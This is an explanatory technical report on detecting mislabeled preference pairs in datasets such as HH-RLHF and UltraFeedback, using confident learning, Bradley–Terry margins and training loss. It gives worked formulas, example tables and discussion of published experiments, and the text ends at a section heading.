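# Confident learning and training-loss signals for finding mislabeled preference pairs

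## What is a mislabeled preference pair, and how can a trained model reveal one?

Developers train chat models partly on preference data. Each record shows which of two responses to a prompt a person or an AI judge preferred, and some of these records are wrong. Rereading all of them is slow and expensive, so researchers use a method from earlier work on classification. They train a model on the whole dataset, errors included, and then look for records whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. Confident learning compares the labels with a model's predicted probabilities. Related methods use the training loss, the quantity that training reduces.

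In HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built from crowd workers' comparisons of chatbot responses, one prompt is "How do you study for a test efficiently?" The response recorded as chosen reads, in full, "That's a tough one." The response recorded as rejected is a paragraph of sensible advice about splitting up the material, reviewing it daily and staying rested. Hardly anyone would prefer the first response, so the label is almost certainly backwards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten models on this dataset to score responses. On average, the models scored the rejected response far higher, even though this pair was in their training data.

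They could do so because the model uses one set of parameters for every pair. Thousands of other records show a real answer beating an empty one, and training on each moves the parameters in the same direction. Only the reversed record moves them the opposite way. To fit it, the model would have to learn an exception for this one prompt, and a short training run gives it little opportunity to do that. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on training from human feedback that developers usually train such models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

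A scoring model can still learn the majority pattern when many labels are wrong, but the gap between its scores for the two responses shrinks. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained a scoring model on each version. With DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, as the base, accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The score gap shrank much sooner, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, it halved at about 33%.

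Finding mislabeled pairs this way depends on the errors being scattered. If annotators share a bad habit, the model learns it, and its scores contradict the careful labels instead. Even random noise causes a milder form of this problem. In the same experiment, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 on the clean data to 0.39 at a 50% swap rate. A model that favors longer responses tends to contradict a correct label when the better response is shorter.

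### Scores, margins and loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one recorded as chosen and the other as rejected. That ordering is the pair's recorded label. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A pair of bad answers can therefore still be labeled correctly.

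A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give each response a single score. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response, $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, and $m = r_c - r_r$ for the margin. Then

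$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to making the recorded labels as probable as possible. Three margins show how the loss behaves:

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss |
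|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The loss falls steadily as the margin rises, and it equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the margin is zero. For a single model at a single point in training, sorting pairs from highest loss to lowest therefore gives the same order as sorting them from lowest margin to highest. In the table, reversing the label of a pair with margin 2 changes the margin to −2 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13, a difference of exactly 2. The margin equals the loss under the reversed label minus the loss under the recorded label, so a negative margin means that the reversed label would fit better.

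Wang and colleagues' ten reward models gave the study-advice pair a mean margin of −5.86. A model with exactly that margin assigns the recorded label a probability of about 0.3%.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so a response's score is meaningful only when compared with another response's score. The 0.3% also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, which is an assumption about how people choose. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, and the 0.3% is only as accurate as that approximation.

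Many developers now skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preference pairs directly, a method known as DPO. The model in training is called the policy, and a frozen copy from before training serves as the reference. DPO uses the same loss, with an implicit margin in place of the difference between two scores:

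$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected response by 6. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.

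This margin measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. A policy may therefore have a positive margin and still give the rejected response the higher probability, perhaps because that response is much shorter. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit margin is zero and every loss is 0.69. A DPO policy can contradict a pair's label only after training on other pairs has changed the policy.

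### Flipped, close and contested pairs

The study-advice record is a flipped pair, meaning its label is the reverse of the preference it was meant to record. An annotator's mistake or a fault in the pipeline can cause this. UltraFeedback is a large preference dataset in which an AI judge scored and critiqued the responses. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, sorted the dataset's records by the score of the chosen response and found top scores of 10 next to highly negative critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Dataset builders commonly form pairs by taking the highest-rated response as chosen and a lower-rated one as rejected, so a mistaken 10 can make a poor response the chosen one.

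In a close pair, the two responses are nearly equal in quality, and either label is defensible. In one HH-RLHF example, the prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Wang and colleagues report a mean margin of 0.0027 for this pair, which is practically zero. Close pairs get labels because the interface often requires one. Lambert describes an eight-point preference scale with no midpoint, so annotators cannot record a tie. Developers then reduce the eight points to a binary label, which erases the difference between slight and strong preferences. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), which manually sorts unreliable labels in HH-RLHF into six sources, describes the same pressure when both responses are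 poor. Without a "both are bad" option, annotators choose arbitrarily or fall back on trivial details.

A contested pair is one on which careful annotators disagree because their criteria or tastes differ. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One response gives the figure with a warning, and the other declines and offers the number of a poison hotline. The responses differ greatly, so this is not a close pair. Annotators who prioritize information will choose the first, those who prioritize caution will choose the second, and neither group is mistaken. UltraFeedback's raw labels score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, but a version widely used for DPO combines them into one verdict per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, that verdict must favor one over the other.

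Contested pairs are a problem for the whole approach. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent two groups of people with opposite and equally settled preferences. A reward model trained on a mixture of their labels will drift towards the larger group's preferences and contradict the smaller group's. The resulting negative margin looks just like one caused by a labeling slip.

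### Two models of how labels go wrong

Researchers who study these methods need some assumption about which labels end up reversed. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define two. Under the simpler one, every label in a clean dataset has the same chance ε of reversal, whatever the responses look like. This fits a misclick or a swapped column. If $p$ is the probability that the recorded label would have had without such accidents, then its probability with them is

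$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

a formula that *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses to estimate the flip rate, the share of reversed labels, from comparisons that the model did not train on. With ε at 0.1, no recorded label can have a probability below 0.1, however strongly the scores oppose it. At a margin of −5.86 the loss would be about 2.3 instead of 5.9. Ordinary training makes no such allowance, and for that reason flipped pairs stand out so sharply in the loss.

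The formula can recover ε only if ε is below one half, because replacing ε with 1 − ε and $p$ with 1 − $p$ leaves the result unchanged. A dataset with 10% of its labels reversed is therefore indistinguishable from one with the opposite true preferences and 90% of its labels reversed. Every method that flags contradicted pairs has to assume that most labels are right, which the labels alone cannot confirm.

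In Im and Li's other model, a label is more likely to be reversed when the two responses are closer in true reward. The label matches the true preference with probability $\sigma(d/\omega)$, where $d$ is the true difference in reward between the better and the worse response and $\omega$ sets how uncertain the annotators are. With $\omega = 1$, a pair with a true difference of 4 is mislabeled about 2% of the time and a pair with a difference of 0.5 about 38% of the time. The rate approaches 50% as the difference shrinks to zero. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies the same scheme to labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. It calls the scheme more realistic than uniform noise because annotators disagree more on ambiguous cases.

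That seems right for human judgment, but it makes mislabeled pairs harder to detect. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a true difference of 4 and half have a difference of 0.5. If every pair has the same chance of reversal, half the errors fall on the clear pairs, where a decent model will strongly contradict the wrong label. Under the closeness model with ω at 1, about 95% of the errors fall on the close pairs. Even a perfect reward model would give those errors a margin of only −0.5, and ordinary estimation error will give plenty of correctly labeled pairs similar margins. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) also prove, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, that a single label carries too little information to settle such a pair. A detection method's test score therefore depends heavily on the kind of noise its testers chose, and uniform reversals make the test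 easier.

### Counting right and wrong flags

A flag marks a pair's recorded label as probably wrong. The simplest rule flags every pair with a negative margin, while stricter rules flag only pairs with margins well below zero. To test a rule, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they often reverse some labels on purpose and record which ones. The counts below are invented and describe a dataset of 10,000 pairs with a flip rate of 10%.

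| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correctly labeled | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of mislabeled pairs that the method flags, here 700 of 1,000 (70%). The false-flag rate is the share of correctly labeled pairs that it flags, here 900 of 9,000 (10%). Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are mislabeled, here 700 of 1,600 (44%). Luo and colleagues call recall "detection" and the false-flag rate "swamping". In their view, swamping determines whether a correction procedure is usable, and papers routinely leave it out.

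Precision is only 44%, even though the method catches most flipped pairs and flags a small share of the correct ones, because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones nine to one. Even a small share of the correct pairs is therefore a large number of false flags. If 30% of the pairs were flipped and the method kept the same recall and false-flag rate, it would flag 2,100 flipped pairs and 700 correct ones, and precision would rise to 75%. Readers need the flip rate to interpret a precision figure, since flagging at random gives a precision equal to the flip rate.

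The table has no row for close or contested pairs. In a test with planted errors, a close pair counts as flipped if the researchers reversed it and correct if they didn't, even though either label would be acceptable. In a real dataset with no planted errors, someone has to decide how to count a flag on such a pair, and the measured precision depends on that decision.

Finding a suspect pair is separate from deciding what to do with it. A developer can delete a flagged pair, reverse its label, give it less weight in training or send it back to an annotator, and a false flag does much more harm under some of these treatments than others. Deleting a good pair loses one example, whereas reversing its label adds a new error to the data. The method of Luo and colleagues has a separate constant for each step. One sets how strongly the policy must contradict a pair before the pair loses any weight,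 and the other determines whether the most strongly contradicted pairs only lose weight or have their labels reversed. This report is about finding suspect pairs, and it discusses treatment only where the results help show whether the flags were right.

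## How does confident learning work, and what changes when the data are pairs?

Flagging every pair with a negative margin treats a recorded label with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.01. A stricter rule needs a cut-off, which confident learning computes from the dataset. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed the method in *Confident Learning* for classification, where each example belongs to one of several classes, and released it as the Python package cleanlab. The method needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with images, text and any other data a model can classify.

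### From probabilities to confident counts

Each probability has to come from a model that did not train on that example, because a model that has trained on a wrong label for long enough may give that label a high probability. Northcutt and colleagues obtain these held-out probabilities for a whole dataset by four-fold cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three, apply it to the fourth, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

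The next step sets a threshold for each class. For class $j$ it is the mean held-out probability of $j$ among the $n_j$ examples labeled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labeled } j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

Suppose a classifier of animal photos has a threshold of 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, because it gives dogs higher probabilities on average. A photo counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the photo counts towards the most probable one, and if none does, the method leaves it out. A photo labeled fox with a dog probability of 0.9 therefore counts as a dog mislabeled as a fox. If its dog probability were 0.7 and its fox probability 0.3, the method would leave it out, even though dog is still the more probable class.

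The counts form a table, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint, with a row for each recorded label and a column for each inferred class. Cells on the diagonal hold examples whose label and inferred class agree, and the other cells hold suspected errors. Because the table omits uncertain examples, the method scales each row up to the total number of examples with that label. Suppose 100 photos are labeled fox, and the method counts 60 as foxes, counts 20 as dogs and omits 20 as uncertain. After scaling, the row has 75 foxes and 25 dogs, so the estimated error rate among fox labels is 25%. The scaling assumes that errors are as common among the omitted examples as among the counted ones, which causes trouble with preference pairs.

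### Which examples to flag

By default, the method flags every example in the off-diagonal cells. Northcutt and colleagues also test a baseline without thresholds, which flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label. Two other rules use the scaled table to decide how many examples to remove. "Prune by class" takes the estimated number of errors for each label and removes that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. "Prune by noise rate" treats each off-diagonal cell separately, removing the examples with the largest gap between the other class's probability and the recorded one's. A fifth rule removes only the examples that both pruning rules select.

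To test the rules, Northcutt and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. With 20% of the labels wrong and errors possible between any two classes, the default rule had a recall of 86% and a precision of 67%. These figures imply that it flagged about one in ten of the correctly labeled photos. Pruning by class raised recall to 96% but lowered precision to 64%. With 40% of the labels wrong, the default rule reached 91% recall and 78% precision, though precision rose partly because there were more errors to find.

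Some false flags come from features of the text that the model cannot detect, such as sarcasm. Northcutt and colleagues used a simple bag-of-words classifier on Amazon product reviews, where the label is the customer's star rating. Most of the suspected errors looked reasonable to them, except for sarcastic reviews. "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" had one star, and the method proposed five. They had removed two-star and four-star reviews beforehand because these are hard to tell apart from one-star and five-star reviews and could have inflated the error counts. Close pairs in preference datasets are similarly ambiguous, but nobody has marked which pairs are close.

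### From classes to pairs

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first. If the pairs are entered in that order, they all have the same label, "first is better". The threshold for "second is better" would then be an average over no examples, and a classifier could get a perfect score by always answering "first". Each pair therefore has to be entered with its responses in random order, or in both orders.

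Northcutt and colleagues do not treat pairs, so the following is a derivation from their definitions. Let $s = \sigma(m)$ be the held-out probability of a pair's recorded label, where $m$ is the held-out margin. A reward model scores each response separately, so $s$ stays the same when the two responses trade places. Enter every pair twice, once with the chosen response first and the label "first is better", and once with the rejected response first and the label "second is better". In both entries the recorded label has probability $s$ and the opposite label has probability $1 - s$. Each class then contains exactly one copy of every pair, so both thresholds equal the mean of $s$ over all $N$ pairs:

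$$t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A pair counts as correctly labeled when $s \ge t$. It counts as an error when the opposite label reaches the threshold, which means $1 - s \ge t$. If $t$ is above 0.5, no pair can meet both conditions, and the method flags a pair exactly when

$$s \le 1 - t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m \le -\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The method doesn't count pairs with $s$ between $1 - t$ and $t$. If $t$ is below 0.5, the model predicts held-out labels worse than a coin toss would, and some pairs meet the threshold for both labels. The method then uses the more probable label and flags every pair with a negative margin.

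The flip rate follows from the same counts. If $F$ pairs count as errors and $K$ pairs count as correct, both rows of the table contain the same two numbers, and scaling them leaves

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{F}{F+K}.$$

The choice among the five rules also gets simpler. The opposite label's probability minus the recorded label's is $1 - 2s$, so the pairs with the largest gap are also the pairs with the lowest $s$. Both pruning rules and the rule that combines them therefore remove the same pairs.

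### Eight pairs

Take eight pairs with the following held-out probabilities for their recorded labels:

| Probability of the recorded label | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | counts as correct |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | counts as correct |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | counts as correct |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | counts as correct |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | counts as correct |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | not counted |
| 0.45 | −0.20 | not counted |
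| 0.10 | −2.20 | flagged |

The probabilities add up to 5.40, so $t$ = 5.40/8 = 0.675, and a pair is flagged if its probability is below 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, which corresponds to a margin of −0.73. Only the last pair is below this cut-off. The model's prediction for the 0.45 pair also contradicts its label, but 0.45 is above the cut-off, so that pair isn't flagged. One pair counts as an error and five count as correct, so the estimated flip rate is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

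The pruning rules would remove one sixth of the eight pairs, which is 1.33 pairs and rounds to one. On a dataset a thousand times larger with the same mix of probabilities, the default rule would flag the 1,000 pairs at 0.10. The pruning rules would remove 1,333 pairs, including a third of those at 0.45, even though all the pairs at 0.45 were left out of the confident counts as uncertain.

For a scorer that ignores response order, confident learning reduces to a margin rule with an automatic cut-off. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others, but with this scorer the two classes cannot differ. The thresholds can differ if the model reads both responses in one prompt and favors whichever comes first. Suppose such a model has a threshold of 0.80 for "first is better" and 0.65 for "second is better", with the higher threshold offsetting its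 bias toward the first response. A probability of 0.7 against the recorded label is then enough to flag the pair if it favors the second response, but not if it favors the first.

The automatic threshold $t$ measures how well the model predicts the recorded labels, so it is low for a dataset full of close pairs, and a low $t$ makes pairs easier to flag. At $t = 0.9$, the method flags pairs when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 or below, while at $t = 0.6$ it flags them at 0.4 or below. The method therefore requires the least evidence on the datasets where the model is least informative. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF contains far more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, so the threshold for HH-RLHF is probably closer to 0.5.

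Label errors have a similar effect, because they shrink the gap between the scores. In the same paper's tests with UltraFeedback, the probabilities of the better responses moved towards 0.5 as the share of reversed labels grew. Northcutt and colleagues mention using a high percentile instead of the mean, which would make the rule stricter, but they leave that for future work.

### Does the chance of an error depend on the pair?

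Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on an example's true class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into a thousand classes, this allows some errors to be much more likely than others. A leopard can have a high chance of being labeled "jaguar" and almost no chance of being labeled "bathtub". With pairs, the two classes are the positions "first" and "second", which whoever enters the data assigns arbitrarily. The assumption therefore reduces to the same flip rate for every pair, which is the simpler of the two noise models that Im and Li define.

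The table of counts also loses information when the data are pairs. On ImageNet, the largest off-diagonal cell held 645 images labeled "projectile" that confident learning counted as missiles, and the next held 539 labeled "tub" that it counted as bathtubs. These cells show that the classes overlap and that many of the flags are not mistakes. For pairs, the table has only one error count, which mixes slips with close and contested pairs. A developer could recover some of the detail by making a separate table for each topic or annotator. Expectation–maximization, an iterative statistical method, is another way to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

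If every pair has the same flip rate $\varepsilon$, and the model's probabilities reflect only that rate, the method flags every flipped pair and no correct pair. Correctly labeled pairs have $s = 1 - \varepsilon$, flipped pairs have $s = \varepsilon$, and the threshold $t$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. At a flip rate of 10%, $t$ is 0.82 and the cut-off is 0.18, which lies between the flipped pairs at 0.10 and the correct pairs at 0.90. Northcutt and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the predicted probabilities may be wrong as long as the errors do not move them across a threshold.

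The result is very different if close pairs are mislabeled more often. In the earlier dataset, half the pairs have a true reward difference of 4 and half a difference of 0.5. If errors follow Im and Li's second model at ω = 1 and the method has a perfect reward model, the mean probability of the recorded labels is 0.747, so the cut-off is 0.253. The method flags wrong labels on clear pairs, which have a probability of 0.018, but misses those on close pairs, which have a probability of 0.378. Every flag is right, but the method finds only 4.5% of the errors and estimates a flip rate of 1.8% when the true rate is about 20%.

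The estimate fails because the scaling step applies the counted pairs' error rate to the uncounted pairs, and here nearly all the errors are in the uncounted group. Flagging every negative margin would catch all the errors in this example, but only because the model is perfect.

The rate at which people depart from a reference score seems to vary from pair to pair. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, ten experts each compared the same 200 pairs of crystals by their band structures, which are diagrams of the energies that electrons can have in a material. A numerical score also ranked the crystals. If two experts departed from the score at constant rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, each independently of the pair, they should disagree with each other on a share $e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$ of the pairs, which is 32% if both rates are 20%. The observed disagreement was lower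 than predicted for 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, because experts tended to depart from the score on the same crystals.

Shared difficulty or a shared criterion that the score lacks could produce this pattern, and either would violate the assumption of a constant, independent error rate. The paper argues for a shared criterion, based on an analysis that accounts for difficulty. In its larger training set, 21% of the votes disagreed with the score, but the paper estimates that only about 5% of the labels were reversed. Most of the votes flagged would therefore have been deliberate choices if every disagreement had been treated as an error.

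Wang and colleagues tried traditional techniques for learning from noisy labels and concluded that they suit preference data badly because they are typically "instance-independent", meaning they don't account for differences between individual examples. This objection is plausible, but they give no results for the techniques they tried. The only one they cite is a 2014 method that differs from confident learning and mixes a model's own predictions into its training labels.

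There seems to be no published reply to this objection for confident learning, but the method's definitions partly answer it. The method flags each pair using that pair's own probability, so the flags do depend on the individual pair. The assumption of a constant flip rate matters for the estimated number of errors, the pruning rules that use that number, and the proof that the method finds exactly the mislabeled examples. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the estimated flip rate than to the ranking of suspect pairs.

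In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) side with Wang and colleagues. They call it "ungrounded" to assume that annotation errors are independent of the content, and they try to model the dependence directly. They replace ε with a separate flip probability for each pair, which a small logistic regression predicts from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. Long responses, for instance, take more effort to compare and may lead to more mistakes. These features do not depend on which response the label favors, so the regression can learn that some kinds of pair are error-prone without knowing which labels are wrong. With one label per pair, however, the data alone give little basis for separating an accidental flip from a close call, so the method needs an extra assumption and its answer depends on the choice of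 features.

### How much calibration matters

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.8, for example, that label matches the recorded one 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident. Northcutt and colleagues argue that confident learning tolerates this because it only checks whether a probability reaches a threshold, the average for that class. If a model stretches all its probabilities for a class by the same linear formula, the threshold changes in the same way and the counts stay the same. MIT's 2024 lecture *Advanced Confident Learning* adds that the method also accepts raw model outputs in place of probabilities, since rescaling the outputs makes no difference.

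When the method uses raw margins for pairs, its threshold is the mean margin, and it flags any pair whose margin is at or below minus that mean. Multiplying all the margins by ten therefore doesn't change which pairs it flags. It can change the result if the method uses probabilities, because the sigmoid is not linear. Among the eight pairs, tenfold margins would move the 0.45 pair to 0.12 and the 0.60 pair to 0.98. The threshold would rise to 0.76, the method would flag two pairs instead of one, and the estimated flip rate would go from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4, even though the order of the pairs would stay the same. Overconfidence thus makes the confident counts equivalent to the plain rule of flagging every negative margin.

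If labels flip at a constant rate ε, a calibrated model's probabilities stay between ε and 1 − ε, which gives a simple check for this problem. For the estimated rate of 1 in 6, those limits are 0.17 and 0.83. Four of the eight pairs lie outside them, at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, so either the model is overconfident, the flip rate is not constant, or the estimate is too high.

Published calibration figures for reward models are only indirectly useful here, because confident learning needs probabilities that match the recorded labels of the dataset under inspection, including the wrong ones. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to measure the calibration of reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. In this benchmark, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. A model can be well calibrated on a benchmark with carefully verified answers and still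 be overconfident about crowd workers' choices.

### Keeping a prompt in one fold

Cross-validation protects against memorized labels only if nothing in the training folds reveals the held-out label. Preference data often break this condition because one prompt can appear in several pairs. Suppose a dataset builder makes three pairs from four responses to a prompt, each with the top-rated response as chosen. If the top rating is a mistake of the kind that Argilla found in UltraFeedback, all three pairs could be flipped. When a random split puts them in different folds, the model that scores one pair has trained on the other two, which both label the bad response as chosen. The held-out probability of the wrong label is then too high, and the error goes unnoticed.

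All pairs with the same prompt should therefore go in the same fold, including both orders of each pair. Ideally, pairs with nearly identical prompts should also share a fold. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* follows the same principle when it tests whether its model can recognize crystals that chemists have actually made. It scores the model only on pairs with chemical compositions that did not occur in training.

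Using four folds also means training four reward models, which takes a lot of compute when each is a large language model. Northcutt and colleagues avoided this training on WebVision, a collection of over a million web images, by using an existing model that had not been trained on the dataset's labels. Finding the suspected errors then took three minutes on a laptop. A public reward model could be used the same way for preference pairs if it had not been trained on them. But it would reflect the preferences of whoever labeled its training data, so some of its disagreements with the recorded labels would come from differences in taste.

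### Tests on preference data

Cleanlab, the company behind the software, tried it on preference data early on. In *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) ran HH-RLHF through the company's commercial product and showed two of the problems it found. In one, the user asks how to make a piñata, and the rejected response explains how, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. They report finding many more pairs in which the chosen response describes the subject of the question without answering it.

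The piñata label does look wrong, so this kind of software can find real errors in a well-known dataset. But the post is a vendor's demonstration that ends by inviting readers to try the product. It doesn't state how many pairs the software flagged, how many of those were mislabeled, or how the pairs were entered. Two hand-picked examples could come from software with high precision or very low precision. In the documentation for its open-source package, Cleanlab warns users not to accept the suggested labels blindly, because many may be wrong. For a flagged pair, the suggested label is always the reverse of the recorded one, so accepting suggestions automatically would reverse every flagged pair.

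No published study seems to have applied the full confident learning method, with held-out probabilities, thresholds and counts, to preference pairs and measured its precision. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data, does not appear to include it.

The closest test covers one part of confident learning, the ranking behind its pruning rules. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed some of the labels to imitate biased annotators. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response in one experiment, and 4.17% to favor the more flattering response in another. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and ranked the pairs by the probability it gave the recorded label, lowest first.

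Min and colleagues measured each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly picked reversed pair ranks as more suspicious than a randomly picked unreversed one. Random ranking gives 0.5, and ranking by probability reached only about 0.6. Their own method uses influence functions to estimate how much each training pair raises or lowers the model's loss on a separate set of trusted pairs. It reached 0.80 for the length bias and 0.71 for flattery.

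An AUC of 0.6 is weak when so few labels are wrong. Suppose the scores of reversed and unreversed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, and a cut-off falsely flags 10% of the unreversed pairs. In the length experiment, an AUC of 0.6 would then give a recall of about 18% and a precision of about 11%, while an AUC of 0.8 would give about 46% and 25%.

The comparison puts confident learning at a disadvantage, though. The influence method used trusted pairs chosen to expose the bias being tested, such as 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won, while ranking by probability used no trusted data. The planted errors were all biased in the same direction, so the reward model could learn the bias as if it were a real preference. The probabilities used for ranking also appear to come from the same model that had trained on the reversed labels for four passes, long enough to memorize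 some of them. Cross-validation is meant to prevent this by scoring each pair with a model that was not trained on it.

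## What do reward-model margins show about a pair's label?

Flagging preference pairs by their margins largely began with the ten-model experiment behind the study-advice example. Wang and colleagues held back 10% of HH-RLHF's roughly 170,000 pairs for validation. On the rest they trained ten reward models, each starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and shuffled the order of the data for each one. For every pair $i$ they then computed the mean margin and its spread over the $M = 10$ models, where $m_{i,k}$ is the margin from model $k$:

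$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} m_{i,k}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left(m_{i,k} - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean margin, even though all ten models had trained on them. The conference version of the work, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports about 15% for a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

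Averaging over ten models matters because a single model's margin depends a good deal on chance in training. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) also trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their margins on the benchmark RewardBench. The variance of the margin averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts, so the typical standard deviations were about 1.5 and 0.3. A chat pair with a margin of −1 from one model could easily have a positive margin from another.

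### The check against GPT-4

Wang and colleagues tested whether low margins indicate wrong labels by having GPT-4 choose the better response in each validation pair. They sorted the pairs by mean margin, split them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label in each group.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean margins | 16.4% |
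| Mean margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest mean margins | 95.6% |

If GPT-4's choices are correct, flagging the 500 pairs with the lowest margins has a precision of about 84%. But those pairs are only the lowest 3% of the roughly 17,000 in the validation set. Flagging every pair with a negative margin would include many more, including those just below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the label about half the time. GPT-4's agreement with the labels rose with the margin, so the precision of this broader rule should be between 46% and 84%.

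GPT-4's reliability is also uncertain here. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. Those figures seem to come from comparisons of finished chatbots' answers, which were probably easier to judge. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate. The prompt also asked GPT-4 for a single verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness, so its choice on a contested pair depends on how it balances the two.

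### Retraining on each tenth of the data

In a second test, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six were all useful. The model trained on the highest-margin group was not the best. Its training loss fell very quickly while its validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to simple surface patterns in those pairs.

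Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups raised the accuracy of models trained on them to roughly that of models trained on normal data. The original labels therefore cannot be purely random, because a model trained on random labels would be right about half the time under either labeling. The pairs must contain a consistent signal that contradicts the rest of the dataset.

The labels on these pairs aren't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues picked the pairs because models trained on the whole dataset score the rejected response higher, so a model trained only on these pairs will tend to learn the opposite of the majority pattern. Even if the pairs reflect a minority's considered preferences, that model would do poorly on the validation set, and reversing the labels would improve its accuracy.

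Wang and colleagues' experiments on the full dataset raise a similar doubt. An ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, while a model trained with the lowest 10% of labels reversed stayed stable. The ordinary model's peak was higher when measured against the original validation labels, but not against GPT-4's labels. They attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. But random errors cannot help a model predict the labels of pairs it has not trained on. If the ordinary model did gain from noise, that noise must have been partly systematic, meaning that the crowd workers had some habit or preference that GPT-4 lacks.

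### Training-set margins and held-out margins

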